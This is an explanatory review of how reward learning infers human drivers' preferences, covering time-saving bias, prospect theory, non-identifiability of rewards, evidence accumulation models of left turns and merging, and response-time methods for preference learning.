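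Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, measured the error in a driving simulator. Twelve drivers covered 8.5 km at 30 km/h, then were told to drive the same road again and save exactly three minutes. They repeated the task over 28.3 km, with a first drive at 100 km/h. They could see a speedometer but had no information about time or distance.

| | Starting from 30 km/h | Starting from 100 km/h |
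|---|---|---|
| Average speed needed | 36.4 km/h | 121.5 km/h |
| Average speed driven | 45.5 km/h | 113.5 km/h |
| Time the drivers thought they had saved | 3.56 minutes | 3.25 minutes |
| Time they actually saved | 6.14 minutes | 2.21 minutes |

The drivers estimated their own average speed to within about 1 km/h, but they misjudged what that speed would achieve. Their answers to a written version of the problem were similar.

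Because the experimenters set the goal, the gap between three minutes and 6.14 is an error, not a preference. A learner given only the drives would infer that these people wanted to save six minutes on one road and two on the other. The sample was small, and the clock in most real cars might reduce the error, but the error does not seem to be confined to the simulator. Eriksson and colleagues describe a field study in which Peer and Solomon questioned taxi drivers and other drivers about the trips they were making. Both groups misjudged the time savings, but the taxi drivers' errors were smaller.

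Peer (2010), in *Speeding and the time-saving bias*, concluded that the bias may also help explain why drivers sometimes prefer an excessive speed and break the limit. If so, an automated car that inferred its goals from their speeds would learn to give saving time more weight than the drivers do.

### A yellow light and a $500 ticket

Risk creates a similar ambiguity. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket, but if they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fee.

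The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Some questions gave the exact chance, some mentioned that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated, and some gave no figure. Participants had eight seconds to answer in one set of questions and as long as they liked in the other.

In every condition, more people chose to stop than to accelerate, even though accelerating had the better expected outcome when the chance of red was 5% rather than 95%. The noisily rational model cannot reproduce this preference for stopping in the 5% condition, because with two options it never gives the worse one a probability above one half, however low β is.

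Kwon and colleagues compared it with a model based on cumulative prospect theory, an account of risky choice from behavioural economics. In this theory, people distort both the size of gains and losses and their probabilities. The formula for the probability of a loss is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

where δ = 1 means no distortion and lower values inflate small probabilities. If δ is 0.69, for example, a 5% chance counts as about 11%. The expected cost of the ticket is $25, but the driver acts as if it were about $56, and would rather pay a late fee of $40 than take the chance. A second formula can make losses count for more than equal gains. The model then applies the noisily rational formula to the distorted values, so the driver still makes random errors on top of the systematic ones.

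The two models fitted the choices about equally well when the risk of a red light was high. When the risk was low, prospect theory fitted much better, and in its fitted version drivers overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running one.

This is good evidence against the noisily rational model for choices like these, but weaker evidence for prospect theory. The prospect theory model has several more adjustable parameters, and Kwon and colleagues tested it on the same choices they had fitted it to. They mention the danger of overfitting. Participants also answered a survey about imaginary money and did no actual driving.

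Another explanation is that people dislike running red lights for reasons unrelated to the ticket, which would be a preference rather than a distortion. This dislike is unlikely to be very strong, because participants chose the better option 93% of the time when the two options differed widely in expected outcome. But even a mild dislike could tip a close decision, just as an inflated 5% could.

An engineer can use the fitted model to predict whether an oncoming driver will stop without knowing whether the driver dislikes running red lights or miscalculates the risk. But the engineer needs to know which it is to decide what an automated car should do at a yellow light, because only the dislike is worth copying.

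### Why more recordings do not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so this kind of ambiguity is always present. More data can resolve some ambiguities, such as whether drivers prefer wide roads or fast ones, but not this one, because the theorem holds even for a learner that already knows exactly what the driver would do in every situation.

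It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three absurd explanations that do very well by this standard:

- The driver wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The driver gets a reward for every action that he or she in fact takes, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
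- The driver gets a penalty for every action that he or she in fact takes, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs a program that reproduces the driver's behaviour, plus a line or two of code. Every other explanation must also reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it would need extra facts, such as how badly this driver misjudges time savings and at which speeds.

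They do not prove this last step. People's real wants and limitations may be the most compact description of how they drive, since these produce the driving. If so, any program for an absurd explanation would have to contain the sensible one and would be slightly longer.

Even if that is right, favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out the reversed account, in which drivers reliably act against what they want, because it adds only two minus signs. A car that adopted the reversed reward would try to drive as badly as it could.

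The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People rely on such assumptions all the time and often agree about them. For example, people who see a driver reverse into a bollard assume the driver didn't mean to hit it.

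### Learning the bias from data

With a few assumptions of this kind, a computer might learn people's biases instead of relying on a researcher's list of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who walked around small grids looking for high-reward squares. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged probabilities, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some also made random errors.

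Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model how a person turns a map and a reward function into behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 maps, so it could learn how the person plans and then infer the rewards on the rest. In another, they gave it no rewards and instead assumed that people are roughly rational, by first training the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner and then adjusting it to fit the person's behaviour.

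They scored each inferred reward by letting a perfect planner pursue it and measuring how much of the available true reward it collected.

| How the learner models the person | Reward collected, average over all types | Reward collected, short-sighted person | Actions predicted correctly, short-sighted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% | 82.8% | 54.1% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% | 77.0% | 53.5% |
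| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 82.6% | 56.1% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 62.8% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The learner with no assumption that people are roughly rational predicted the short-sighted person's actions better than the others, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. An engineer who judged these models by their predictions would have picked the one with the worst inferred reward.

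Learning the bias helped on average, but not for the short-sighted person. The neural network planned imprecisely, which lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that treated the short-sighted person as rational, the score was 87.5%, better than any of the learned versions. But the exact planner failed badly with people who made random errors, scoring less than 9% in one case.

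Mistaking a short-sighted person for a rational one did much less damage on Shah and colleagues' grids than in Chan and colleagues' tests. The difference in scoring probably explains part of this. On the grids, a planner can do well as soon as it identifies the best square, even if it is wrong about all the others. The log loss used in Chan and colleagues' tests penalizes any confident mistake about the reward. The accuracy a car needs is probably somewhere in between, since a slightly wrong weight on comfort hardly matters but a wrong weight on braking distance might.

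### How wrong the model can be

No model of a driver will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result suggesting that small model errors can lead to large reward errors, and another suggesting that they usually lead to small ones.

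The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recordings and any model of the driver, there is a possible driver who behaves as closely to the model as you like and would very likely produce those recordings, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. This construction is contrived and unlike real drivers, because it changes the driver's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings. Such a driver might be likely to turn the wheel by 10.0 degrees but very unlikely to turn it by 10.1.

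The encouraging result excludes such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the weight on speed makes a driver less likely to wait, raising it further must not make waiting more likely again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the driver's real ones and is zero when they agree. The constant c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the weights. The formula bounds the squared error, so dividing the divergence by four halves the largest error the guarantee allows. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate the condition. They also assume that the recordings and the driver's true planner together identify a single reward, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

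For short-sightedness, they also bound the divergence by the error in the discount γ, but this bound can be very loose. If there are two actions, no reward is larger than 1, and the learner assumes that γ is 0.99 when the driver's is 0.989, the formula allows a divergence of about 36. For comparison, the divergence between a driver who always waits and a model that gives waiting a probability of one half is only 0.69. The guarantee holds here but is of no practical use, so the experiments are more informative.

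In most of these, Hong and colleagues simulated the biases, and the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. A learner that modelled them as near-perfect pilots inferred the wrong landing spot. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the learner's model, its estimate improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

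This does not contradict Chan and colleagues, because treating a short-sighted driver as noisily rational is not a small error. But the test was easy, because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the researchers improved the learner's model by adding a copy of the players' behaviour in a game whose goal they already knew. For drivers, a better model has to come from another source, such as experiments that measure what people see, how they judge it and how long they take to respond.

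## Deciding when to turn across oncoming traffic

Where people drive on the right, a driver turning left must judge whether the gap in the oncoming traffic is long enough. Studies of this decision have usually looked only at whether the driver went. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, also measured how long drivers took to go, and found that the timing could rule out explanations that fitted the choices.

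### Sixteen drivers at a junction

Sixteen people aged 22 to 34 drove around a simulated town, using a steering wheel, pedals and a 65-inch screen. At each left turn they had to stop at the line, and as they did, an oncoming car appeared on the far side of the junction, 90, 120 or 150 metres away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving. It kept a constant speed of between 54 and 135 km/h, depending on the distance and arrival time. Each driver had about 120 left turns to make, and the researchers analysed 1,878 in total.

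The drivers went ahead of the other car in 47% of these turns. They went more often when it was further away and when it would take longer to arrive. When it was 90 metres and 4 seconds away, the sixteen drivers went only 11 times in total.

The researchers measured response time from when the oncoming car appeared to when the driver first pressed the accelerator. Drivers who turned ahead of the car took longer to start when it was more seconds away, but its distance had no detectable effect on their response time. This is surprising because a six-second gap is more attractive than a four-second one, and people usually make easy choices quickly.

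Decisions to wait had no measurable response time, because a driver who decides to wait does nothing that shows up in the recording. Some drivers pressed the accelerator and then stopped short. They may have changed their minds, or decided to wait and inched forward to be ready.

### How evidence accumulates

Evidence accumulation models try to explain both the choice and its timing. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that apply such models to traffic, and give the standard equation as

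dD = v dt + σ dW.

D is the driver's running total of evidence for going rather than waiting. In each short interval dt, it changes by v dt, where v is the drift, plus a random amount σ dW, where σ sets the strength of the noise. If v is 0.5 and σ is 1, then in a simulation with steps of a hundredth of a second, the drift adds 0.005 at each step, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.1. Over a full second, the drift adds 0.5, while the noise partly cancels out and typically adds or subtracts about 1 overall. The same driver can therefore make different decisions about identical gaps.

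The driver goes when D reaches an upper boundary, a, and decides to wait when it reaches a lower one, −a. A higher boundary makes decisions slower and more consistent. D usually starts at zero, but if the driver already favours going before they look at the oncoming car, D starts closer to the upper boundary and needs less evidence to reach it. Many models also add a delay for seeing the car and moving the foot.

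Psychologists developed these models for laboratory tasks in which the evidence stays the same until the person responds, so that v is constant. At a junction the evidence changes while the driver is deciding. Zgonnikov and colleagues made the drift proportional to

T + wd − θ,

where T is the other car's time to arrival in seconds, d is its distance in metres, w is how much a metre counts compared with a second, and θ is the point at which the evidence favours neither option.

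*Are you sure?* (Bontje and Zgonnikov, 2024), a later simulator study, used the same expression and estimated w at 0.109 and θ at 14.0. With these values, a car that is 90 metres and 6.5 seconds away gives 6.5 + 0.109 × 90 = 16.3, which is above 14 and so favours going. This sum falls by about 2.5 a second as the car approaches, so after 0.9 seconds it drops below 14 and the evidence starts to favour waiting. If the drift were constant, the model would keep adding evidence for going until the car reached the junction.

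### A boundary that falls as the car approaches

A changing drift does not explain why drivers were slower to accept longer gaps. If the boundary is fixed, a longer gap gives stronger evidence for going, and the total should reach the boundary sooner. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore let the boundary fall as the car came closer:

boundary = ± b₀ / (1 + exp(−k(T − τ))).

The boundary is close to b₀ when the oncoming car is far from arriving, half of b₀ when T equals τ, and close to zero when the car is about to arrive. The constant k sets how sharply the boundary falls. Because the turn itself takes time, a driver with four seconds has to decide on less evidence than a driver with six, who can keep looking.

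They compared this model with two simpler ones.

| Drift | Boundary | Fits the choices | Fits the slower responses to longer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Yes | No |
| Changes with the gap | Constant | Yes | No |
| Changes with the gap | Falls as the car approaches | Yes | Yes |

All three models fitted the choices about equally well, so a researcher who had recorded only choices would have had no reason to prefer the third.

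The full model has eight adjustable parameters, which increases the risk of overfitting. To check for this, the researchers fitted it to the group's average behaviour in eight of the nine combinations of distance and time and used it to predict the ninth, repeating the process for each combination. The predictions were mostly accurate. The predicted response times were least accurate for the car that was 150 metres and 4 seconds away, which was travelling at 135 km/h.

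It is less certain that the boundary falls. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on left turns, studied oncoming cars that sped up or slowed down. According to Bontje and colleagues, a falling boundary did not improve the fit to those data, but a starting point closer to "go" did. Two other studies in the review, one on yellow lights and one on pedestrians, estimated a separate boundary for each time to arrival. Both found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate times to arrival, which a steadily falling boundary cannot reproduce.

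### Two drivers who want the same thing

An example without noise shows why this matters for learning rewards. Two drivers wait at the same junction and watch the same car. For both, the evidence for going rises by 0.5 a second for two seconds, peaks at 1.0, and then falls by 1 a second as the car gets near. The first driver has a boundary of 0.8 and goes after 1.6 seconds. The evidence never reaches the second driver's boundary of 1.2. It falls to −1.2 after 4.2 seconds, when the driver decides to wait.

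Suppose both drivers care equally about safety and time. A reward model fitted only to their choices does not include a boundary, so it can only represent the difference between them as a difference in reward. The second driver will therefore appear more afraid of a collision or in less of a hurry.

The boundary could itself be a kind of preference, since a driver who particularly dislikes making mistakes has a reason to collect more evidence before acting. Some economists derive accumulation models this way, by assuming that a person keeps gathering evidence until the expected benefit is no longer worth the delay. On that view, part of the difference between the two drivers reflects what they want. But a high boundary could also come from inexperience or habit, and an engineer would not want a car to copy a learner driver's hesitation. The model separates how much evidence a driver needs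 from how strong the evidence is, but it does not explain why the driver needs that much.

Distraction may cause a similar problem by weakening the drift. One study in the review found that a mentally demanding second task made pedestrians respond more weakly to the evidence about an approaching car. If drivers react the same way, a distracted driver will seem to care less about the size of the gap.

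### How well the models hold up

Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on left turns, braking, steering, overtaking and crossing the road on foot. Seven of them compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold, where a driver brakes, for example, as soon as the car ahead appears to grow at a certain rate. Five favoured accumulation, one found that accumulation was a partial improvement, and one favoured the threshold. In recordings of real near-crashes, drivers' response times also depended on how quickly the situation became critical, which a fixed reaction time cannot explain.

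This is reasonable support for accumulation as an account of timing, though the five favourable results are not independent, because two used the same data and the other three share an author. Of all 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review.

Accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of model. An ordinary statistical regression predicted brake timing better in one study, and a neural network predicted pedestrians' crossing decisions about as well in another. Only ten of the 28 publications tested a model on data not used to fit it, whether withheld observations, a withheld condition or a separate dataset. Accumulation models still look more promising than a fixed reaction time for simulating realistic traffic, and Waymo already uses one in its model of how a careful driver avoids collisions.

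These models are less useful so far for working out what a particular driver wants. Half of the publications fitted a single set of parameters to all their participants' data combined. An average boundary cannot show whether one driver waited because of a high boundary or because of a strong dislike of risk. The left-turn study is one of the few that also fitted each driver separately. Its model matched the choices of most of the sixteen drivers well, but did not match those of one driver.

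### Confidence, attention and emergencies

Bontje and Zgonnikov filled a gap in the earlier left-turn study by asking 17 drivers to press one button when they decided to go and another when they decided to wait. A truck blocked the view until the decision began, when the oncoming car was 70 or 90 metres away and 5.5 or 6.5 seconds from arriving. After each turn, the drivers rated their confidence in their decision from 1 to 5.

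Larger gaps again led to slower responses, whether the driver went or waited. When the gap was larger, drivers who went were more confident in their decision and drivers who waited were less confident. These ratings could help a reward learner, because if a driver turns down a large gap and then reports low confidence, the choice is weak evidence that the driver dislikes gaps of that size.

The ratings fitted best with a single running total that keeps changing for a while after the decision. But the drivers gave them after completing the turn, so the ratings may partly reflect how it went.

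The evidence a driver gathers also depends on where they look. Lu, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation*, analysed more than six hours of real driving with eye tracking. Their model gives a car more weight as evidence while the driver is looking at it. When the evidence was clearer, drivers decided faster whether to change lanes and switched their gaze less often. The model fitted these choices only slightly better than an existing model of attention. The researchers also used eye movements to help identify when a driver was considering a lane change, so the data used to explain the decisions also partly defined them.

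Even so, the study points to a weakness in the lane-change reward models described earlier, which are given the positions of all the surrounding cars. If a driver pulls out without looking at the car behind, such a model will infer that the driver does not mind cutting in.

Drivers have even less opportunity to act on their preferences in emergencies. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) put 58 drivers through three sudden conflicts in a simulator.

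| What happens | Braked | Steered | Average time to brake | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in from the next lane | 54 | 4 | 1.62 s | 2 |
| A car ahead brakes hard | 9 | 49 | 1.42 s | 18 |
| A car ahead changes lanes, with a stationary vehicle in the way | 12 | 46 | 0.73 s | 12 |

The same drivers mostly braked in one conflict and mostly steered in the others, and 32 of the 174 encounters ended in a crash, which the drivers presumably did not want. The researchers' accumulation model includes a measure of each driver's sensitivity to risk, based on the car's speed when the driver began braking and how hard it then braked and swerved. But a driver who notices the danger late also has to brake harder, so slow perception may look like caution in this measure.

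### Response times as evidence about preferences

If hard choices take longer, a response time could reveal how close a choice was. The simplest accumulation model makes this exact. Suppose that the drift is constant and equal to the difference in reward between going and waiting, that the boundary is constant, and that σ is 1. Then

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)), and average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av).

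The first formula is the noisily rational model with β = 2a, so how consistently a person chooses depends on how much evidence they collect. Choices alone reveal only the product of a and v, just as they reveal only the product of β and the size of the rewards, but decision times can separate a from v.

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward, v | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Boundary, a | 1 | 2 |
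| Probability of going | 73% | 73% |
| Average decision time | 0.92 s | 3.70 s |

The two drivers make the same choices, but the second takes four times as long. This is true only if the noise is equally strong in both drivers.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses these formulas to learn preferences from both choices and response times. The times help most when people nearly always choose the same option. If the boundary is 1, a driver goes 98% of the time when v is 2 and more than 99.9% of the time when v is 4. It would take a great many choices to distinguish these two values of v from choices alone, but the average decision time is about half as long when v is 4. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices, adding response times made it easier to identify the option a person liked best.

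*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks and to preferences between images. The method either assumes that the boundary is known or learns the reward divided by the boundary. Dividing by the boundary is harmless if everyone has the same one. But if two drivers care equally and have boundaries of 0.8 and 1.2, the first will seem to care 1.5 times as much as the second. Under the same formulas, estimating the reward from choices alone would instead make the second driver seem to care 1.5 times as much as the first.

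Response times can also correct a distortion that arises when people disagree. Suppose two drivers mildly prefer to take a certain gap (v = 1) and a third strongly prefers to wait (v = −3). Their average preference is −0.33, which favours waiting. With a decision boundary of 1, the first two go 88% of the time and the third almost never does, so the group goes 59% of the time. A single reward function fitted to these choices would therefore favour going. But the third driver decides in less than half the time the others need, which is evidence of a stronger preference.

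Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this by giving fast choices more weight than slow ones. They prove that, with enough data, their estimate approaches the group's true average, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. In a test on people's choices between money now and more money later, their estimate did about as well as a version that was given the boundary, while an estimate from choices alone stayed biased. The main method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but the two drivers at the junction have different ones.

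None of these three methods was tested on drivers, and the left-turn results suggest that the simple formulas would be misleading for them. Drivers were slower to accept longer gaps, so a learner that took slowness as a sign of a close choice would infer that drivers were least sure about the safest gaps. The usual pattern does appear in other driving tasks. In a master's thesis also called *Knowing When to Move*, van Waveren (2026) analysed people's responses to videos of a car approaching a narrow passage from the other side, and found that they took longest when it was least clear who should go first.

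A possible remedy is to compare response times only between similar situations. Bontje and Zgonnikov found that, after accounting for gap size, each extra second of response time was associated with a drop of about 0.7 points in confidence. So a slow response may still indicate a hard choice when compared with the same driver's other responses to the same gap.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is a method built on this principle. It groups comparisons, for example by the person who made them, and uses only the order of the response times within each group. With simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as a standard method to do equally well at learning the size of preferences or predicting choices. When real people compared answers from language models, response times were of little use. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this was because people also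 had to rate and justify each choice, which took time unrelated to its difficulty. Agreement between people was a much better guide to the strength of a preference.

A more basic problem is that recordings of ordinary traffic rarely show when a decision began. Zgonnikov and colleagues could measure their drivers' response times because the oncoming car appeared at a known moment. On a real road, a driver may have been watching the gap for several seconds before reaching the junction. Response times are easier to collect when people compare clips on a screen, but those times reflect how hard the clips were to judge, which may differ from how hard the driving was.

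## Two drivers merging into one lane

In the left-turn experiments, the oncoming car kept a constant speed whatever the waiting driver did, but real drivers react to each other. When two lanes become one, each driver watches the other to see who will give way, and either can settle the question by braking or accelerating. One driver's recorded behaviour therefore depends on what that driver wanted, what they expected the other driver to do, and what the other driver did.

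### Nine pairs in linked simulators

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) studied this under controlled conditions in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, using nine pairs of people in linked simulators. The drivers in each pair could not see each other and wore noise-cancelling headphones playing music. Each saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the pedals. The cars first drove through a tunnel at fixed speeds of about 10 metres per second, so that the drivers could see how fast both were going. The drivers took control once both cars had left the tunnel, at most 50 metres before the lanes joined.

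The researchers told the drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and said that neither had right of way. A driver's steering wheel vibrated if the car strayed from its initial speed. After a collision, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a whole trial. In every trial, the cars would collide if neither driver acted.

Siebinga and colleagues varied the difference in speed (zero or 0.8 metres per second) and the head start, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed. The head start was 0, 2 or 4 metres, and the cars were 4.5 metres long. Each pair drove each of 11 combinations ten times. Of the 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision.

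When neither driver had an advantage, each went first about half the time. In five of the other ten combinations, the same driver went first in every trial without a collision, across all nine pairs.

A head start made a driver more likely to go first, but extra speed made it less likely. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra metre of head start multiplied a driver's odds of going first by about 3, while being 0.8 metres per second faster divided them by about 15. Speed had this effect because drivers mostly let the car that was visibly in front go first, and when two cars are due to arrive together, the faster one must start further back, in this case by about 4 metres.

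The researchers also measured how long the cars stayed on a collision course. This time was typically longest when neither driver had an advantage, and shortest when one driver had a head start and the speeds were equal.

Drivers chose an acceleration, held it, and changed it at only a few moments, so a graph of their speed looks like a series of straight lines. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers do not continuously optimise their expected reward. That seems right, but the pattern is not evidence that drivers never optimise. A driver who finds it tiring to keep rethinking could choose the best available plan at each of those moments and produce the same pattern.

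### A limit on risk instead of a trade-off

Researchers usually model such encounters with game theory, in which each driver chooses the action that maximises their own reward, given what the other is likely to do. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, object that people do not reliably maximise anything, that these models leave out communication, and that most of them reduce driving to a few options such as "merge" and "yield". Their model starts instead from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, that people search only until they find a solution that is good enough.

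They later fitted a model of this kind to the nine pairs, in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024). A preprint, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), sets out the equations. Each simulated driver plans to hold one acceleration for the next six seconds, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

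cost = Σ [(v − v_d)² + a²].

Here v is the car's speed at each moment, v_d is the speed the driver wants, and a is the acceleration. The cost does not depend on the other car.

The driver also has a belief about the other car, which is a range of likely positions for each quarter of a second ahead. This belief depends on the other car's position, its speed as the driver perceives it, and its acceleration over the last four seconds. The range is wider if the other car has been speeding up and slowing down. The drivers therefore communicate through their driving, since a driver who brakes early changes where the other expects the car to be.

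The driver uses the plan and the belief to estimate the probability of a collision. The driver keeps to the plan unless this risk exceeds an upper threshold, and then looks for the least demanding new plan that lowers the risk substantially. Once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver plans again and returns to the desired speed. The thresholds differ between people, and the model also shifts them slightly according to who is ahead and who is faster.

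In one pair, for example, the fitted upper thresholds were 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right driver. If both perceive a risk of 0.55, and we ignore the small shifts, only the left driver acts. The left driver's braking then lowers the risk for both, so the right driver may never need to act. In the recordings of this pair, the left driver took nearly all the action to reduce the risk.

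The researchers fitted each driver's thresholds to the first second after the tunnel and then simulated whole trials. The simulated drivers collided in 29 of 990 trials, almost the same number as the real drivers, and left gaps only 0.3 metres larger on average than the real drivers did. The model also reproduced the effect of a head start and, more weakly, the effect of speed. These results are stronger evidence for the model because the researchers did not fit the thresholds to the gaps or the order of merging. But they tuned the amount of random noise by hand to resemble the human data, and they tested the model on the same people in the same 11 situations. Simulated drivers also sometimes misread each other so badly that one came to a complete stop, which no real driver did.

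A driver who maximises a reward would give up a little speed whenever this reduced the risk enough to be worth it. The drivers in this model do not trade speed for safety while the risk is tolerable, but once it is not, they require a sufficiently safe plan. They also predict where the other car will be without considering what its driver wants, such as whether that driver cares more about speed or safety.

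A reward learner that studied only the right driver would infer that the driver hardly minded the risk of a collision. But the recordings show only that the right driver tolerated the risk that remained after the left driver had acted. If the left driver had been less accommodating, the right driver might have braked just as hard.

The fitted thresholds have a similar weakness. As Siebinga and colleagues point out, a single trial shows only whether the risk exceeded a driver's threshold, not by how much. Each person also met the same partner 110 times. The right driver may have had a high tolerance for risk from the start or learned that the left driver always gave way.

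### Stopping short for a pedestrian

A more ambitious study kept the idea that people pursue rewards and asked how much psychology one has to add to it. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, began with five habits that researchers had already observed when drivers meet pedestrians:

- Drivers who are giving way brake harder than they need to and stop well short of the pedestrian.
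- Drivers who are not giving way speed up.
- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is giving way.
- They then set off before that car has completely stopped.
- Pedestrians also slow down before crossing ahead of a car that is not giving way.

In the simplest model, each person repeatedly picks the change in speed that will leave them best off half a second later. They gain from progress and lose from being on a collision course, effort, discomfort, and ignoring the other's priority. The researchers then added mechanisms from psychology and tried a wide range of settings to see which habits each version could produce.

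| What simulated people do | Habits the model can produce |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward half a second ahead | The two involving pedestrians and a car that is giving way |
| Also reason about the other person's intentions | In some versions, slowing down ahead of a car that is not giving way, but neither of the drivers' habits |
| Look further ahead and consider how their own actions will affect the other person | All except slowing down ahead of a car that is not giving way |
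| Also see imperfectly, combine what they see over time, and accumulate evidence before acting | All five |

A driver who looks only half a second ahead has no reason to stop short, because braking harder is uncomfortable now and the pedestrian will not respond until later. A driver who looks further ahead wants the pedestrian to cross soon, to avoid a long wait, and can work out that braking harder will make crossing more attractive. This driver therefore brakes harder as a signal, even though the reward function has no term for signalling.

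Imperfect eyesight explains why pedestrians hesitate. A pedestrian might judge that a car is four seconds away, but could be wrong by a second in either direction. If the car arrives a second late, little changes, but if it arrives a second early, it may hit the pedestrian. Equally likely errors in both directions therefore make the pedestrian more cautious. Markkula and colleagues instead tried adding random errors to the value of each action, which is closer to how the noisily rational model treats mistakes. The simulated pedestrians were then as likely to speed up as to slow down.

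Two experiments tested the more complex models. In the first, 60 people in a virtual-reality laboratory decided when to cross between approaching cars. When a car gave way, they tended to cross either early or when it had nearly stopped. Only models that both accumulated evidence and combined noisy observations over time predicted this pattern. In the second, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times. Without further fitting, the final model predicted well how timing and the presence of a zebra crossing affected who passed first.

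Siebinga and colleagues cite this study as evidence that game theory with short-term payoffs is not enough. It is good evidence for that, but the successful model still assumes that people pursue rewards, only with more foresight, less accurate perception and some thought for each other. The rational driver it was compared with plans only half a second ahead, which makes it a weak baseline. Markkula and colleagues also accept that a quite different theory might explain the same habits, such as one in which people follow learned rules of thumb without predicting anything.

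In one of the model's failures, its drivers sped up less than real drivers do when they are not giving way. The researchers suggest that real drivers may also want to spare the pedestrian a long wait. If so, some drivers who speed up towards a crossing are trying to be considerate, and a reward learner that leaves out this motive will wrongly attribute their acceleration to impatience.

### Inferring how far drivers think ahead about each other

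Reward learning methods can infer how people reason about each other along with their rewards. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) assign each driver an "intelligence level", which means only how deeply the driver reasons about others. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and takes the best immediate reward. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and plans accordingly, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

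Drivers above level 0 choose their actions by a version of the noisily rational formula,

P(a) ∝ exp(λQₖ(a)),

where Qₖ(a) is the total future reward that a level-k driver expects after taking action a, and λ does the job of β.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weight each driver gives to progress, comfort and safety. It calculates how drivers at each level would behave if the guess were right, and uses the recording to work out how likely each level is. Suppose levels 1 and 2 are equally likely at first, and the driver takes an action that has a 20% probability at level 1 and a 60% probability at level 2. The probability of level 2 rises to 75%, and a second action with the same probabilities raises it to 90%. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, counting each level in proportion to its probability, and repeats the process until the weights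 settle.

Tian and colleagues trained the method on 30 real merges from a public traffic dataset and tested it on 15 others. In 93% of cases, it correctly reproduced whether a driver yielded. A version that treated every driver as level 1 scored 73%, and one that assigned drivers the roles of leader and follower in advance scored 60%. If each merge counts as one decision, these scores are 14, 11 and 9 out of 15. The original method also generated paths closer to the real ones. The test is too small for the exact differences to mean much, but their direction makes sense. In one example, the level-1 version produced a deadlock in which both drivers tried to give way.

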